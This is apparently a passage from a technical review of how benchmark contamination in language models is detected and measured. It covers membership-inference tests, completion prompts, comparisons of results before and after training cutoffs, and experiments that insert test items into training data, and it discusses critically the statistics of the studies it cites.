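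They also removed the matching, which raised some AUCs and lowered others, by as much as 0.42. On a collection of mathematical web pages, the mismatch raised the AUC of the simple average by 0.29 and lowered that of the compression test by 0.31. So when two sets of text differ in kind, as COPA and CausalProbe do, one can't assume that the error will raise the AUC rather than lower it.

The task is hard because a model usually passes over most of its data only about once, so a single document leaves little trace. Natural text also repeats itself, which makes seen and unseen text harder to tell apart. However, Wang and colleagues cite work by Hayes and others that succeeded on pretraining data by training many additional models for comparison. This method is far too expensive for auditing a benchmark, and an outsider could hardly imitate a commercial model's training closely enough.

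Anyone who still wants to use these scores on a benchmark could first train a simple word classifier on the two sets of text. If the classifier can tell them apart without the model, a difference in the model's scores is not evidence of exposure. For Wikipedia, even a perfect membership test would have the same limit as a text search, because it would mark nearly every METER passage as seen, whether or not the model retained it.

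### Asking the model to reproduce the text

Other tests check whether the model can reproduce the text. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, gave a model the name of a dataset, the part of it they were testing (such as the training or test set), the beginning of an item and its label. They told the model to finish the item exactly as it appears in the dataset. For comparison, they also requested a completion without naming the dataset. If the completion is much closer to the original when the dataset is named, the model has probably trained on that item.

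The test used ten items from each part of a dataset. In the best version, GPT-4 compared the model's completions with the originals, and one exact match or two near matches were enough to call that part contaminated. These verdicts agreed with those of human judges in 92% to 100% of cases. Because the judges were also looking at the completions, the figure shows how well GPT-4 recognises a match, not how often a match means contamination. The method indicated that GPT-4 had trained on the test sets of AG News and XSum, both built from news reports, and WNLI, a set of sentence pairs.

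A model that completes a benchmark item correctly may not have been trained on it. "Time Travel in LLMs" gives an example from WNLI in which the first sentence describes a dog chasing a cat up a tree and ends "It waited at the top." When the prompt named the dataset, GPT-4 completed the item correctly with "The cat waited at the top." Without the name, it wrote a longer sentence. But anyone who knows that WNLI items replace a pronoun with a noun could produce the right answer without having seen this one. Reproducing a long passage with unpredictable details is much better evidence that the model was trained on the text.

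In *OLMo-Detect*, this method had an AUC of 0.49, no better than chance. A later prompting test by the same two researchers also did no better than chance. The *OLMo-Detect* evaluation was harder than the original because it used single texts rather than groups of ten, and because most of its texts came from large collections whose names are little help in predicting what comes next. The result still means that a model's failure to reproduce a text is very weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. Companies also train their models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, which would make a news passage look unseen.

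*Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to causal graphs, which are diagrams whose nodes are variables and whose arrows run from each cause to its effect. Many studies test models on BNLearn, a public repository whose graphs date from the 1990s. The researchers gave models such as GPT-4 a graph's name and some of its contents and asked for the rest. They scored the answers by F1, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction.

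| Graph | All variables, from the name alone | All arrows, given the variables |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Cancer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Earthquake | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Child | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Insurance | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Alarm | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Four graphs from recent papers | 0.00 each | 0.00 each |

The perfect scores in the last column are weaker evidence than they look, because general knowledge could explain some of them. Given smoking and cancer as variables, a model can draw the arrow without having seen the graph. General knowledge is a harder explanation to accept when a model lists the variables from the graph's name alone, because the word "Alarm" doesn't indicate which medical measurements the graph includes.

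The zeros for the recent graphs are surprising at first. One of these graphs concerns Alzheimer's disease, and another method that relies on a language model's knowledge reached an F1 of 0.54 on it, so general knowledge should have been enough to score above zero. Perhaps the model declined to guess because the prompts ask for a named dataset. If so, the perfect scores on the old graphs are stronger evidence of memorisation, because the model was not filling gaps by guessing. Srivastava and colleagues caution that low scores don't rule out memorisation.

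The equivalent test for METER would ask for something that only the benchmark contains, such as the four wrong options that Gemini wrote for the question about Godflesh. A model could work out the right answer from Wikipedia, but not those options. If it reproduced them from the question alone, the finished item must have leaked. Asking it to continue the passage would instead test whether it had memorised the article. If it succeeded, that would be a good reason to drop the item from a test of reading.

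### Testing a whole dataset at once

Weak evidence about single texts can add up. Suppose that seen texts score higher than unseen ones by a tenth of a standard deviation. The AUC is then only about 0.53, useless for any one text. But the standard error of a difference between two averages shrinks as the number of texts grows, and with *n* texts in each group the test statistic is roughly

t ≈ 0.1 × √(n/2).

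For 1,000 texts in each group this is about 2.2, which would happen by chance little more than once in a hundred times.

Dataset inference, a method from Maini and colleagues, compares the suspect texts with a set of texts that the model has certainly not seen. It uses half of each set to find which of many membership scores separate the two sets, and combines those scores into one. It then runs a statistical test on the other half. With about 1,000 texts, the method distinguished the training and held-out portions of every part of The Pile, and it gave no false positives when the model had seen neither set.

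The same arithmetic magnifies any other difference between the sets, so if the comparison texts are slightly newer or plainer, a thousand of them will make that difference significant too. Matching sets are rare, and *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) found a detectable difference even between two random selections of blog posts by one author. It proposes having a language model write the comparison set, then checking whether the suspect model's scores distinguish the real texts from the artificial ones better than the wording alone does.

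*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested both methods, and a third called CoDeC, at the size of a typical benchmark. CoDeC puts another item from the same dataset in front of each text. This usually helps a model that hasn't trained on the dataset, so if it often lowers the model's confidence, the model has probably trained on something similar. Across 25 models, the three methods gave 335 verdicts, of which 201 (60%) were correct.

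Under the most favorable conditions, using Pythia models and 2,000 documents from each portion of The Pile, dataset inference was right in 28 of 32 cases, CoDeC in 16 and the artificial comparison set in 12. CoDeC classified every portion as seen, including those set aside before training. The artificial set failed because 2,000 documents are too few to train a model to imitate them convincingly. Dataset inference lost its advantage when the comparison texts did not truly match the texts being tested, for example when a benchmark's test set was used to check its training set.

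No such comparison set exists for METER's passages, for the same reason that *OLMo-Detect* excludes Wikipedia. A result for the whole dataset would also not show which items to remove.

### What a closed model allows

Most of these tests need more access to a model than a company's service provides. Chi and colleagues could not run Min-K% Prob on GPT or Claude because the companies that run these models no longer return the log-probabilities of a user's input. The remaining tests use the text the model generates or require permission to train the model further.

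| Test | Needed from the model | Also needed |
|---|---|---|
| Min-K% Prob | Log-probability of each input token | A threshold from similar texts of known status |
| Dataset inference | The same | About 1,000 suspect texts and a matching unseen set |
| CoDeC | The same | Other items from the dataset |
| N-gram coverage | Text only | Many continuations of the same opening |
| Guided completion, graph reconstruction | Text only | The dataset's name and part of its contents |
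| Fine-tuning comparison | Permission to train the model further | A matching unseen set |

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* uses n-gram coverage, which counts the runs of words that a model's continuations share with the real text. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes the model on part of the suspect dataset and measures how much its completions change. The theory is that training on familiar material brings back patterns the model learned earlier, so its completions change more than they would after training on unfamiliar material.

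Benchmark makers can create the missing comparison set, at least for their own questions, by withholding a random share of them. If Li and colleagues had written 6,000 items and published a random 4,000, the other 2,000 would match the published ones in wording, subject and date. If a later model assigned systematically higher probability to the published questions than to the withheld ones, it had probably trained on them. Auditors could also compare the model's accuracy on the two sets, which requires only its answers and so works for closed models.

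## Comparing events from before and after the end of training

A model can't have memorised a report of an event that happened after its developer collected the training data. Benchmark makers can therefore split their items by event date and compare the model's scores before and after its training cutoff, the official end date of its training data. If the model scores lower on the later events, memory may have helped it with the earlier ones. The comparison needs only the model's answers, so it works on closed models, and the passage can stay in the prompt.

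But a drop in the score has two possible parts:

drop = help from memory on the earlier events + extra difficulty of the later questions.

A second model can help separate the effect of memorization from a difference in difficulty if its training data ended before both groups of events. It saw neither group in training, so the drop in its score from the earlier events to the later ones measures the difference in difficulty.

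### CRAB before and after January 2022

In 2023 Romanou and colleagues split CRAB's news events at January 2022, which they took as the official end of training for GPT-3 and GPT-4. They gave the models the news articles with each question. They scored the answers by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for each possible answer and has a maximum of 100.

| Task (score before → after January 2022) | GPT-4 | GPT-3 | Flan-Alpaca |
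|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the main cause from four events | 63.3 → 44.5 | 64.5 → 54.5 | 44.1 → 35.4 |
| Did one event cause the other, yes or no? | 76.5 → 72.0 | 56.9 → 57.5 | 62.1 → 58.7 |
| Pick one of four strengths for the link | 43.1 → 46.7 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.2 → 10.7 |
| Rate the link from 0 to 100 | 56.4 → 53.5 | 26.6 → 25.2 | 22.0 → 21.3 |

Romanou and colleagues point to "a substantial drop" in the first and last tasks and suggest that memorised knowledge of the events can affect performance. The drop is substantial in the first row, but hardly so in the last. The two bottom rows measure nearly the same thing, because the researchers sorted the 0-to-100 ratings into the same four strengths. GPT-4 lost 2.9 points on one and gained 3.6 on the other, so changes of a few points probably mean little. Any argument that memorisation affected the scores therefore depends on the multiple-choice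 task.

Flan-Alpaca is the obvious candidate for the second model because its pretraining text predates everything in CRAB's later group. It is a small open model built on Flan-T5, which *The Flan Collection* (2023) describes as a fine-tuned version of Google's T5. T5 was trained on the web corpus C4, according to *GPT-4 as Evaluator* (2024), and *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) traces C4 to a single crawl from April 2019.

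Some events in the earlier group happened before the web crawl used to train Flan-Alpaca. The Panama Papers came out in 2016, and the Equifax data breach and the MeToo movement made news in 2017. These three stories supply 548 of CRAB's event pairs. Another 573 come from the Notre-Dame fire, the Amazon fires, the Black Lives Matter protests and the European floods. The crawl can't have included coverage of these, except perhaps of the Notre-Dame fire, which happened in the same month. Flan-Alpaca could therefore have been trained on coverage of about half the earlier material, but with only 3 billion parameters it probably retained little. Most of its 8.7-point drop on the multiple-choice task is more likely due to harder questions.

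Subtracting Flan-Alpaca's 8.7-point drop from the others leaves 10.1 points for GPT-4 (18.8 − 8.7) and 1.3 for GPT-3 (10.0 − 8.7). GPT-4 therefore shows some sign of relying on memory, and GPT-3 shows almost none. If Flan-Alpaca's drop also came partly from losing the help of memory, the true figure for GPT-4 would be higher.

Even the 10-point extra drop may not be reliable. If the task has one question for each of CRAB's 384 events, with half on each side of the date, the margin of error on that drop is around 14 points, or somewhat less if the models tend to miss the same questions. Subtracting one model's drop from the other's also works only if harder questions lower every model's score by the same number of points. Random guessing would score about 25, so Flan-Alpaca's lead over guessing shrank from 19 points to 10, and GPT-4's shrank from 38 to 20. Both lost about half their lead,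 so GPT-4 shows no extra drop when the losses are measured as proportions.

The mix of questions may have changed too. All three models scored 20 to 24 points higher when the correct cause came from the same article as the effect. If such questions were much rarer among the later stories, that alone would lower every score. The paper doesn't report the mix for each period.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the newer stories are harder, or at least different. The researchers trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on 15 of the stories and tested it on the other five. On the yes-or-no task, it scored 62.5 when those five were the most recent and 74.2 when they were chosen at random. Llama 2 7B's score barely changed (51.1 against 51.9), but both scores were close to guessing.

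### CausalProbe-2024

Chi and colleagues put a whole benchmark after the cutoff. They downloaded 967 BBC and 2,702 Guardian articles from 1 January to 29 April 2024 and had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn them into questions. For the easy version, GPT-3.5 imitated an example from an older set of causal questions. For the hard version it worked in stages:

1. Summarise the article.
2. Extract cause-effect pairs from the summary.
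3. Invent some false pairs about the same summary.
4. Combine true and false pairs into multiple-choice questions.

Each version has 3,461 items. The four models tested had official cutoffs between September 2021 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and August 2023 (Claude 3 Opus), all at least four months before the first article. The claim that the articles were new to the models depends on these dates, because the researchers' membership test can't confirm it.

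CausalProbe contains no questions on older articles, so Chi and colleagues compared it with three other benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Source text | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | before 2011 | 75.2 | 93.7 | 94.8 | 99.1 |
| e-CARE | before 2020 | 68.4 | 77.8 | 81.4 | 86.1 |
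| CausalNet | by ChatGPT, 2024 | 67.3 | 85.7 | 89.7 | 93.3 |
| CausalProbe, easy | early 2024 | 61.6 | 71.5 | 73.2 | 75.8 |
| CausalProbe, hard | early 2024 | 56.5 | 65.2 | 67.1 | 69.2 |

Three of the four models scored 7 to 8 points higher on CausalNet than on the older e-CARE, and only Llama 2 scored lower, by about one point. This contradicts Chi and colleagues' claim that performance "decreases monotonically" (falls at every step) as the source text gets fresher. ChatGPT wrote CausalNet's text, which may be new only in date because it repeats what language models already know. Chi and colleagues say something similar when they call CausalNet an intermediate case. But if so, familiarity would matter rather than the date, and nobody has measured familiarity here.

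Comparing the two CausalProbe versions better shows how factors other than freshness affect scores. Both versions come from the same articles, so they are equally fresh, yet every model scored 5 to 7 points lower on the hard one. The gap between e-CARE and the easy version is only a little larger, at 6 to 10 points, so a different way of writing questions could account for most of it. COPA is an even worse comparison because it has two options per question, so random guessing gets half of them right.

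Flawed questions also lower the scores. Seventeen volunteers with at least a master's degree answered 20 questions from the hard version and averaged 87%. The researchers later had three volunteers answer each of 260 hard questions, and on 28 at most one volunteer chose the marked answer. On the other 232, Claude 3 Opus scored 73.3%, four points higher than on the full set, while Llama 2 scored slightly lower. GPT-3.5 wrote the hard questions from the full articles, but on a third of them it later chose a different answer from the one it had marked as correct.

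Models do score low on CausalProbe, and even on the checked questions the best model was well below the volunteers' average. But the data don't show that freshness is the reason. Chi and colleagues are more careful in their appendix, where they concede that a model may not know a recent event but may have read about a similar one.

### Where training really ends

A date split is reliable only if the model's training cutoff is correct. Romanou and colleagues put the end of GPT-4's training data at January 2022. *Dolma* (2024) summarises the developer's own report as placing most of the data before September 2021, with a small amount of later text. A 2026 causal benchmark lists the cutoff as December 2023. OpenAI has sold several models under the name GPT-4, so each date may be right for some version, but a researcher who sees only "GPT-4" in a results table can't tell which events the model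 could have seen.

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) estimated models' training cutoffs from what the models knew. They wrote 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven a week, and had the models answer without any source text. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 2. The researchers then used an algorithm to look for dates when a model's average grade changed abruptly.

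| Model | Developer's cutoff | Abrupt changes found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024 version) | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |
| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | April 2023, August 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | March 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |

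The result for Claude 3 Opus supports CausalProbe's dates. GPT-3.5 Turbo seems to have known some news from early 2022, after its official cutoff, which is a reason for caution about CRAB, although CRAB used a different GPT-3 model. The cutoff a model gives when asked can be wrong. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, nearly three years before the date OpenAI gives.

Pęzik and colleagues interpret several changes in one model as traces of separate training stages. That may be right for some models, but twelve models from nine companies have their first change in February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training stage in the same month. It seems more likely that the questions became harder at that point, or that a source of web text all nine companies used began to provide less text. If so, the test for cutoffs has the same weakness as CRAB, because a change in the questions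 can look like a change in what the models know.

The Wikipedia text a model learned from can be mostly years older than the model's official cutoff. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured which month's text each model predicted best. The open RedPajama models were trained on a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but they best predicted the text of mid-2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in their training data were older versions. New web crawls contain many old copies, and deduplication programs miss copies with small differences.

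However, later training stages can add data from after the pretraining cutoff. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, notes that Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining data ends in September 2025 but its later training data runs to May 2026. Several large Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, gave no cutoff in the sources the review examined.

These errors mostly make a drop look smaller than it should. Memory helps little on some "earlier" events if the model learned little about the last year or two before its cutoff, and it helps on some "later" events if the training data includes text from after the cutoff. The absence of a drop is therefore weak evidence that memory played no part. A wrong cutoff is less likely to explain a large drop, for which the main alternative explanation is that the later questions are harder.

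The way a model answers can also affect the size of the drop. *Global-Liar* (2024) tested GPT models on judging whether statements were true, using 300 from before September 2021 and 300 from after. Every version did worse on the later statements, but the June 2023 version of GPT-4 fell furthest and scored below most of its predecessors. All the versions had the same official cutoff, so something else must have changed, perhaps how readily the model answers "I don't know". Pęzik and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of questions about events after December 2024, while GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% after its break. A benchmark that counts refusals as errors would record very different drops for two models with equally little information about the later events.

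### New events with old causes

Much of what the news reports is not new information. Pęzik and colleagues had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from recent articles, then kept only those whose answers nobody could have known beforehand, which was about one in five. The rejected questions included one on the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021 and one, from an April 2022 article, on the winner of the 2021 Grand National.

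Causal questions are harder to protect from prior knowledge than questions about dates or scores, because general causal rules also apply to new events. If a storm next month brings down power lines and a hospital switches to its generators, a model trained years earlier could explain the switch without reading the report. A good score on new events therefore doesn't prove that the model read the reports carefully.

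General rules also affect what a date split can detect. A model has no memory of particular events from after the end of its training, but it can still apply general rules to them. Accuracy therefore won't drop on questions like the one about the hospital, however well the model remembers older storms. For incidental causes, such as Godflesh's permit trouble, memory should matter more and the drop should be larger. Reporting results for the two kinds of question separately would make a date split more sensitive.

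METER cannot be split into items from before and after the end of training, because its four source datasets all appeared by 2022 and every passage therefore predates the cutoffs of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Someone would have to make new items in the same way from recent events. Using recently created Wikipedia pages would not be enough, because editors still write new articles about old subjects. A page created last week about a 1991 tour, for example, draws on sources that are decades old.

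### Benchmarks that renew themselves

A benchmark also stops being fresh as newer models are released. Google gives August 2024 as the cutoff for its Gemma 3 models, which is after the last article in CausalProbe-2024, and Chi and colleagues have put the benchmark's questions on GitHub. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that by October 2026, the stated cutoffs of Anthropic's newest models had reached June 2026. A benchmark that is fresh for those models can draw on only a few months of news.

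One answer is to generate new items continually. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiLeakBench*, do this with a program that needs no human labour:

1. Search Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia, for facts that changed after a model's cutoff. One example is Lionel Messi's team, which changed from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami in July 2023.
2. Find a version of the Wikipedia article from after the change that mentions the new fact.
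3. Fill in a question template ("What sports team is … a member of?") and use the article as the passage.

Human checkers found 96.7% of the answers to the simplest questions correct. The program can also make questions about older changes in the same way, a feature CausalProbe lacks. Wu and colleagues tested 12 models on changes from before and after their cutoffs, with the passage supplied, and most did worse on the later changes. GPT-4o mini's performance, for example, held steady until its cutoff in October 2023 and then declined. Some models began to decline before their cutoffs, probably because people keep writing about an event for years, so training data contains less about the last months before a cutoff.

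Because the questions came from one program, this is better evidence for an effect of memory than CRAB or CausalProbe provides. But the drop reflects more than the loss of help from memory. In the multiple-choice version, one option was the outdated answer, such as Paris Saint-Germain. As the changes became more recent, Mistral Nemo's share of correct answers fell from 91.0% to 85.5%, while its share of outdated answers rose from 6.4% to 13.3%. The rise of 6.9 points in outdated answers is larger than the fall of 5.5 points in correct ones. So the model's memory seems to have misled it about the newer changes, in addition to any help it gave with the older ones. A question about a new event with no earlier version, such as a first concert missed for lack of permits, would avoid this problem because there would be no outdated answer to remember.

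Wu and colleagues call their samples "strictly contamination-free", which is a little too strong. Their program relies on the date when a fact became true, but news of the fact is often published earlier. Messi announced his move in early June 2023, five weeks before the start date in Wikidata, so a model whose training data ended on 30 June could have been trained on the answer.

Nobody has yet built a causal benchmark that updates automatically in this way. Wikidata records what changed and when, but seldom why, so a person or a language model has to judge the causes. Rerunning CausalProbe's procedure every month would be easy, but volunteers disagreed with about one in ten of its hard questions. Projects that depend on people tend to lapse. In 2025 Wu and colleagues noted that RealTimeQA, which takes its questions from news quizzes, and KoLA, another benchmark designed to be updated, had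 "barely been updated recently".

A date split is of little use if the model can search the web, because the model can look up events from after its training cutoff and may also find the published benchmark. Testers can usually turn search off when they query a model through a developer's interface.

### SemEval-2026 Task 12

The newest large benchmark of this kind follows CRAB's procedure but covers three times as many stories. *SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition with 2,831 questions on 60 news topics from June 2016 to November 2025. GPT-4.1 extracted events from the articles and GPT-4.5 arranged them in timelines. Three language models then scored the possible causes, and three annotators judged them, with moderate agreement (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.51). Each question names an event and offers four possible direct causes, of which several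 may be correct. The system also receives about 20 articles on the topic, some deliberately irrelevant. An answer earns full marks for exactly the right set of causes, half for an incomplete set, and nothing if it includes a wrong one.

The winning system scored 0.95, and memory may have contributed to that. One sample question asks why videos of an assassination circulated on social media, and the correct option is that a man fired twice at Shinzo Abe, the former Japanese prime minister. Anyone who followed the news in 2022 could answer this without the articles. Most other people could too, because the other options include the gunman's arrest and a position Abe held two decades earlier.

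Nine years of news should be ideal for a date split. Cao and colleagues mark GPT-4's cutoff on a chart of the topics' dates but don report separate scores for topics before and after it. They tested GPT-4 on a sample of 200 questions, where it scored 68.7 with the full articles and 70.4 with summaries, so splitting those results by date would take no new experiments. A model with an early cutoff, such as Llama 2, could be used to check for differences in difficulty among topics after September 2022.

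The split is no longer possible for the newest models, because all 60 topics fall before June 2026. The benchmark averages about one topic every two months, so the five months after their training cutoff would add two or three topics at that rate. To get a usable sample, the organisers would have to collect many more stories from each month and test the models before the next models train on the same news.

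## Experiments on models whose training text is known

When questions are split by date, a model could score lower on the later ones because they are harder. With open training data, researchers can look up which texts a model was trained on instead of inferring it from dates. If they also train the model themselves, they can choose at random which texts to include. The seen and unseen items then differ only by chance, so a reliable gap in scores must come from exposure.

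### PubMed sentences in The Pile

Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, tested whether models classify causal statements better when those statements were in their training data. They started with 3,061 sentences from the conclusions of PubMed abstracts, which earlier researchers had labelled as direct causal, conditional causal (hedged with words like "may"), correlational, or stating no relationship. They matched 1,434 of these sentences to their source abstracts. Because the Pile includes PubMed abstracts, they assumed that any model trained on the Pile had been trained on the matched sentences. For unseen text, they took sentences from abstracts published after 2024 and labelled them with a classifier trained on the older set.

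GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each sentence. The researchers report a total of 18,366 sentences, half of them new. That is exactly six times 3,061, the size of the older set, so the total may include only the older set and its paraphrases.

Six of the seven models had trained on The Pile: three sizes of Pythia, GPT-J, and two Dolly models, which are Pythia models further trained to follow instructions. The seventh, Qwen 7B, had not, so it served as a control. In one task, each model sorted sentences into the four classes. In the other, it answered a question by choosing among the original sentence, paraphrases of it and other options. A model that had memorised the original should tend to choose it.

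The Pile-trained models classified 17.5% to 25.1% of sentences correctly, and Qwen classified 32.8% correctly. Random guessing would give 25%. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues report that accuracy on seen and unseen sentences differed by less than 1.5 points, and that the Pile-trained models chose the original 24.8% of the time. They conclude that the models fail because they lack a structured representation of causality, not because they have seen too few examples.

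The results don't support that conclusion, because the models could hardly do the task, and remembering a sentence won't help a model that can't label it. "No relationship" is the right label for 598 of the 1,434 older sentences, so a program that always gave that answer would score about 42%, more than any of the seven models.

The 24.8% has a similar problem. One printed example offers the original, two paraphrases and "I don't know" as answers. A model that understood the question but remembered nothing would choose among the first three and pick the original a third of the time. A rate near 25% suggests that the models were guessing among all four options, so it is weak evidence about their memory.

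The comparison of seen and unseen text is also weaker than it looks. The table cited for the 1.5-point limit compares originals with paraphrases, and only the charts compare seen with unseen sentences. The significance tests on accuracy use four averages from each set, one per class, so they could easily miss a real benefit. One test found a difference (p = 0.001, for Dolly 12B), although the abstract reports none. The sign of that difference suggests that Dolly did worse on the sentences it had seen.

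Several models were more certain of their answers on one set than on the other. But this was also true of Qwen, which hadn't trained on The Pile, so the two sets probably differ in more than exposure.

Even a much stronger model might not benefit from having seen these sentences in training, because the Pile contains them without their labels and the prompt already supplies them. A model that could recite every abstract would still have to judge whether the wording was causal or correlational. A question about why Godflesh missed a concert is different, because the Wikipedia article contains the answer. The models tested are also old (GPT-J dates from 2021, Pythia and Dolly from 2023), and the largest has 12 billion parameters.

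### When exposure can help

A translation experiment shows both problems more clearly. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) added test sentences to the pretraining data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. When they added each sentence with its translation, the larger model gained up to 30 points and the smaller one at most about 9 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation. Adding only the source sentences, which is roughly like showing a model a PubMed sentence without its label, gave small and inconsistent gains.

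The researchers also added test sentences in Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba, languages they had otherwise left out of the training data. Even 100 copies of each sentence with its translation barely changed the 8B model's scores, which stayed below 2 points. So a model may need some basic ability at a task before leaked answers can help it, and the Pile-trained models may have lacked that ability.

Exposure did help in an earlier causal experiment. In *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024) counted causal statements in the open training data of OLMo 7B and BLOOM 7B. "Smoking causes lung cancer" occurs 13,652 times in OLMo's data, and the reverse, "lung cancer causes smoking", 99 times. Both models generally did better on relations that their training data mentioned more often. This correlation alone doesn't prove that exposure helped, because people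 may write more often about relations that are easier to guess.

Researchers invented 100 causal relations between nonsense words such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", inserted statements of them into ordinary documents 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times, and trained OLMo further on the result. The more often a relation appeared, the more accurately the model answered whether one thing caused the other. Adding statements with cause and effect reversed made the model less confident in the correct direction. Common sense can't explain these results because the words are made up.

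METER's questions are closer to those of Feng and colleagues, who asked for a relation that the training text stated, than to those of Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues, who asked for a label that the training text didn't give. But Feng and colleagues' relations were bare statements rather than events in an article, and their model had no passage to read when it answered.

### How many copies it takes

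Most experiments of this kind insert ordinary benchmark questions into the training text. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) combined questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, inserted some into web text a known number of times, and kept 10,000 out for comparison. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio recommended in an influential 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

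| Parameters | Not inserted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Four copies added 6 points for the smallest model and about 16 for the two largest. Training on more text reduced the gain. With 12 copies, the smallest model gained 18 points when it trained on twice the recommended amount of text, but had no measurable gain at 15 times the recommended amount. Many recent models train on more than 10 times the recommended amount.

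Larger models can still learn from very few copies. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models that differed only in that one had extra texts in its training data, repeated up to 256 times. A single copy raised accuracy on three benchmarks when the models trained on 100 billion tokens. With 500 billion tokens, the same number of copies generally had less effect.

The Hubble texts include passages from Wikipedia articles about recent events. Four copies of a passage measurably raised the probability that the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens assigned to the passage's wording, but the model began to get better at continuing passages word for word only at 16 copies. Wei and colleagues didn't ask questions about these passages, so nobody knows how many copies the model would need to answer questions about them.

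A model seems to need many more copies when it has to write out a solution. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, inserted a whole set of competition mathematics problems with their solutions into the training text up to 3,162 times. Their models, with at most 344 million parameters, scored near zero with up to 10 copies and improved sharply at around 100. Fewer copies may be enough for a multiple-choice test like METER, where a vague memory can be enough to answer correctly.

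### Forgetting and recovery

Training on new text can erase the gain from contamination. Bordt and colleagues added four copies of four benchmarks partway through the training of OLMo 7B, and accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. In their smallest model, even the effect of 144 copies eventually vanished. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that a newer model with about a billion parameters also forgot small amounts of contamination.

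Part of the explanation is weight decay, a setting that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every training step. The share of an update made at step t₁ that directly remains at step t₂ is

w = (1 − γλ)^(t₂ − t₁),

where λ is the strength of the decay and γ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step and is held constant here for simplicity. With λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.0003, about 5% remains after 100,000 steps. From the published settings, Bordt and colleagues estimate that the direct contribution of the first 40% of OLMo 7B's training had decayed away by the end, and that of the first 10% for Llama 3 405B. In their tests, models forgot benchmark questions even faster than the formula implies.

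This offers little reassurance for a benchmark built on Wikipedia. The forgetting experiments inserted questions during one stretch of training and never repeated them afterward, but copies and retellings of a Wikipedia article are scattered throughout the training text, so the same facts keep recurring. Bordt and colleagues and Kocyigit and colleagues found that questions spread throughout training left a larger gain at the end than questions concentrated in one part.

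The score gain from contamination can also return after it has disappeared. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) inserted five copies of two test sets, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MBPP (Python exercises), near the start of 25 billion tokens of further pretraining. By the end of that pretraining, the contaminated models did about as well as clean ones. They then trained both groups on separate, uncontaminated problems, using either worked solutions or reinforcement learning. After this training, the contaminated models scored 2 to 4 points higher than the clean ones in nearly every case.

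A 2-point gap for a single model is within the margin of error on GSM8K, which has 1,319 test problems, but nearly all the models moved in the same direction. After reinforcement learning, the contaminated models also did better on similar problems that nobody had planted, so part of that gain did not come from memorizing particular answers.

The result may depend on the number of copies. Schaeffer and colleagues found that after similar training on worked solutions, models that had seen the test solutions more than 10 times assigned them lower probability, apparently because the training displaced what the models had memorised. Commercial models nearly always go through such later training, so a benchmark maker should run a closed-book test on the finished model.

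### Copies and retellings

A model that has memorised a question may fail when the wording changes. Schaeffer and colleagues rephrased their mathematics problems without changing the numbers, and the gain from contamination disappeared. Training on paraphrases alone did not improve the Hubble models' scores on the original MMLU questions. In the fine-tuning experiments of Spiesberger and colleagues, by contrast, reworded duplicates could help about as much as exact copies, while texts on a similar topic gave no such gain. Fine-tuning concentrates the material at the end of training, which may explain much of the disagreement.

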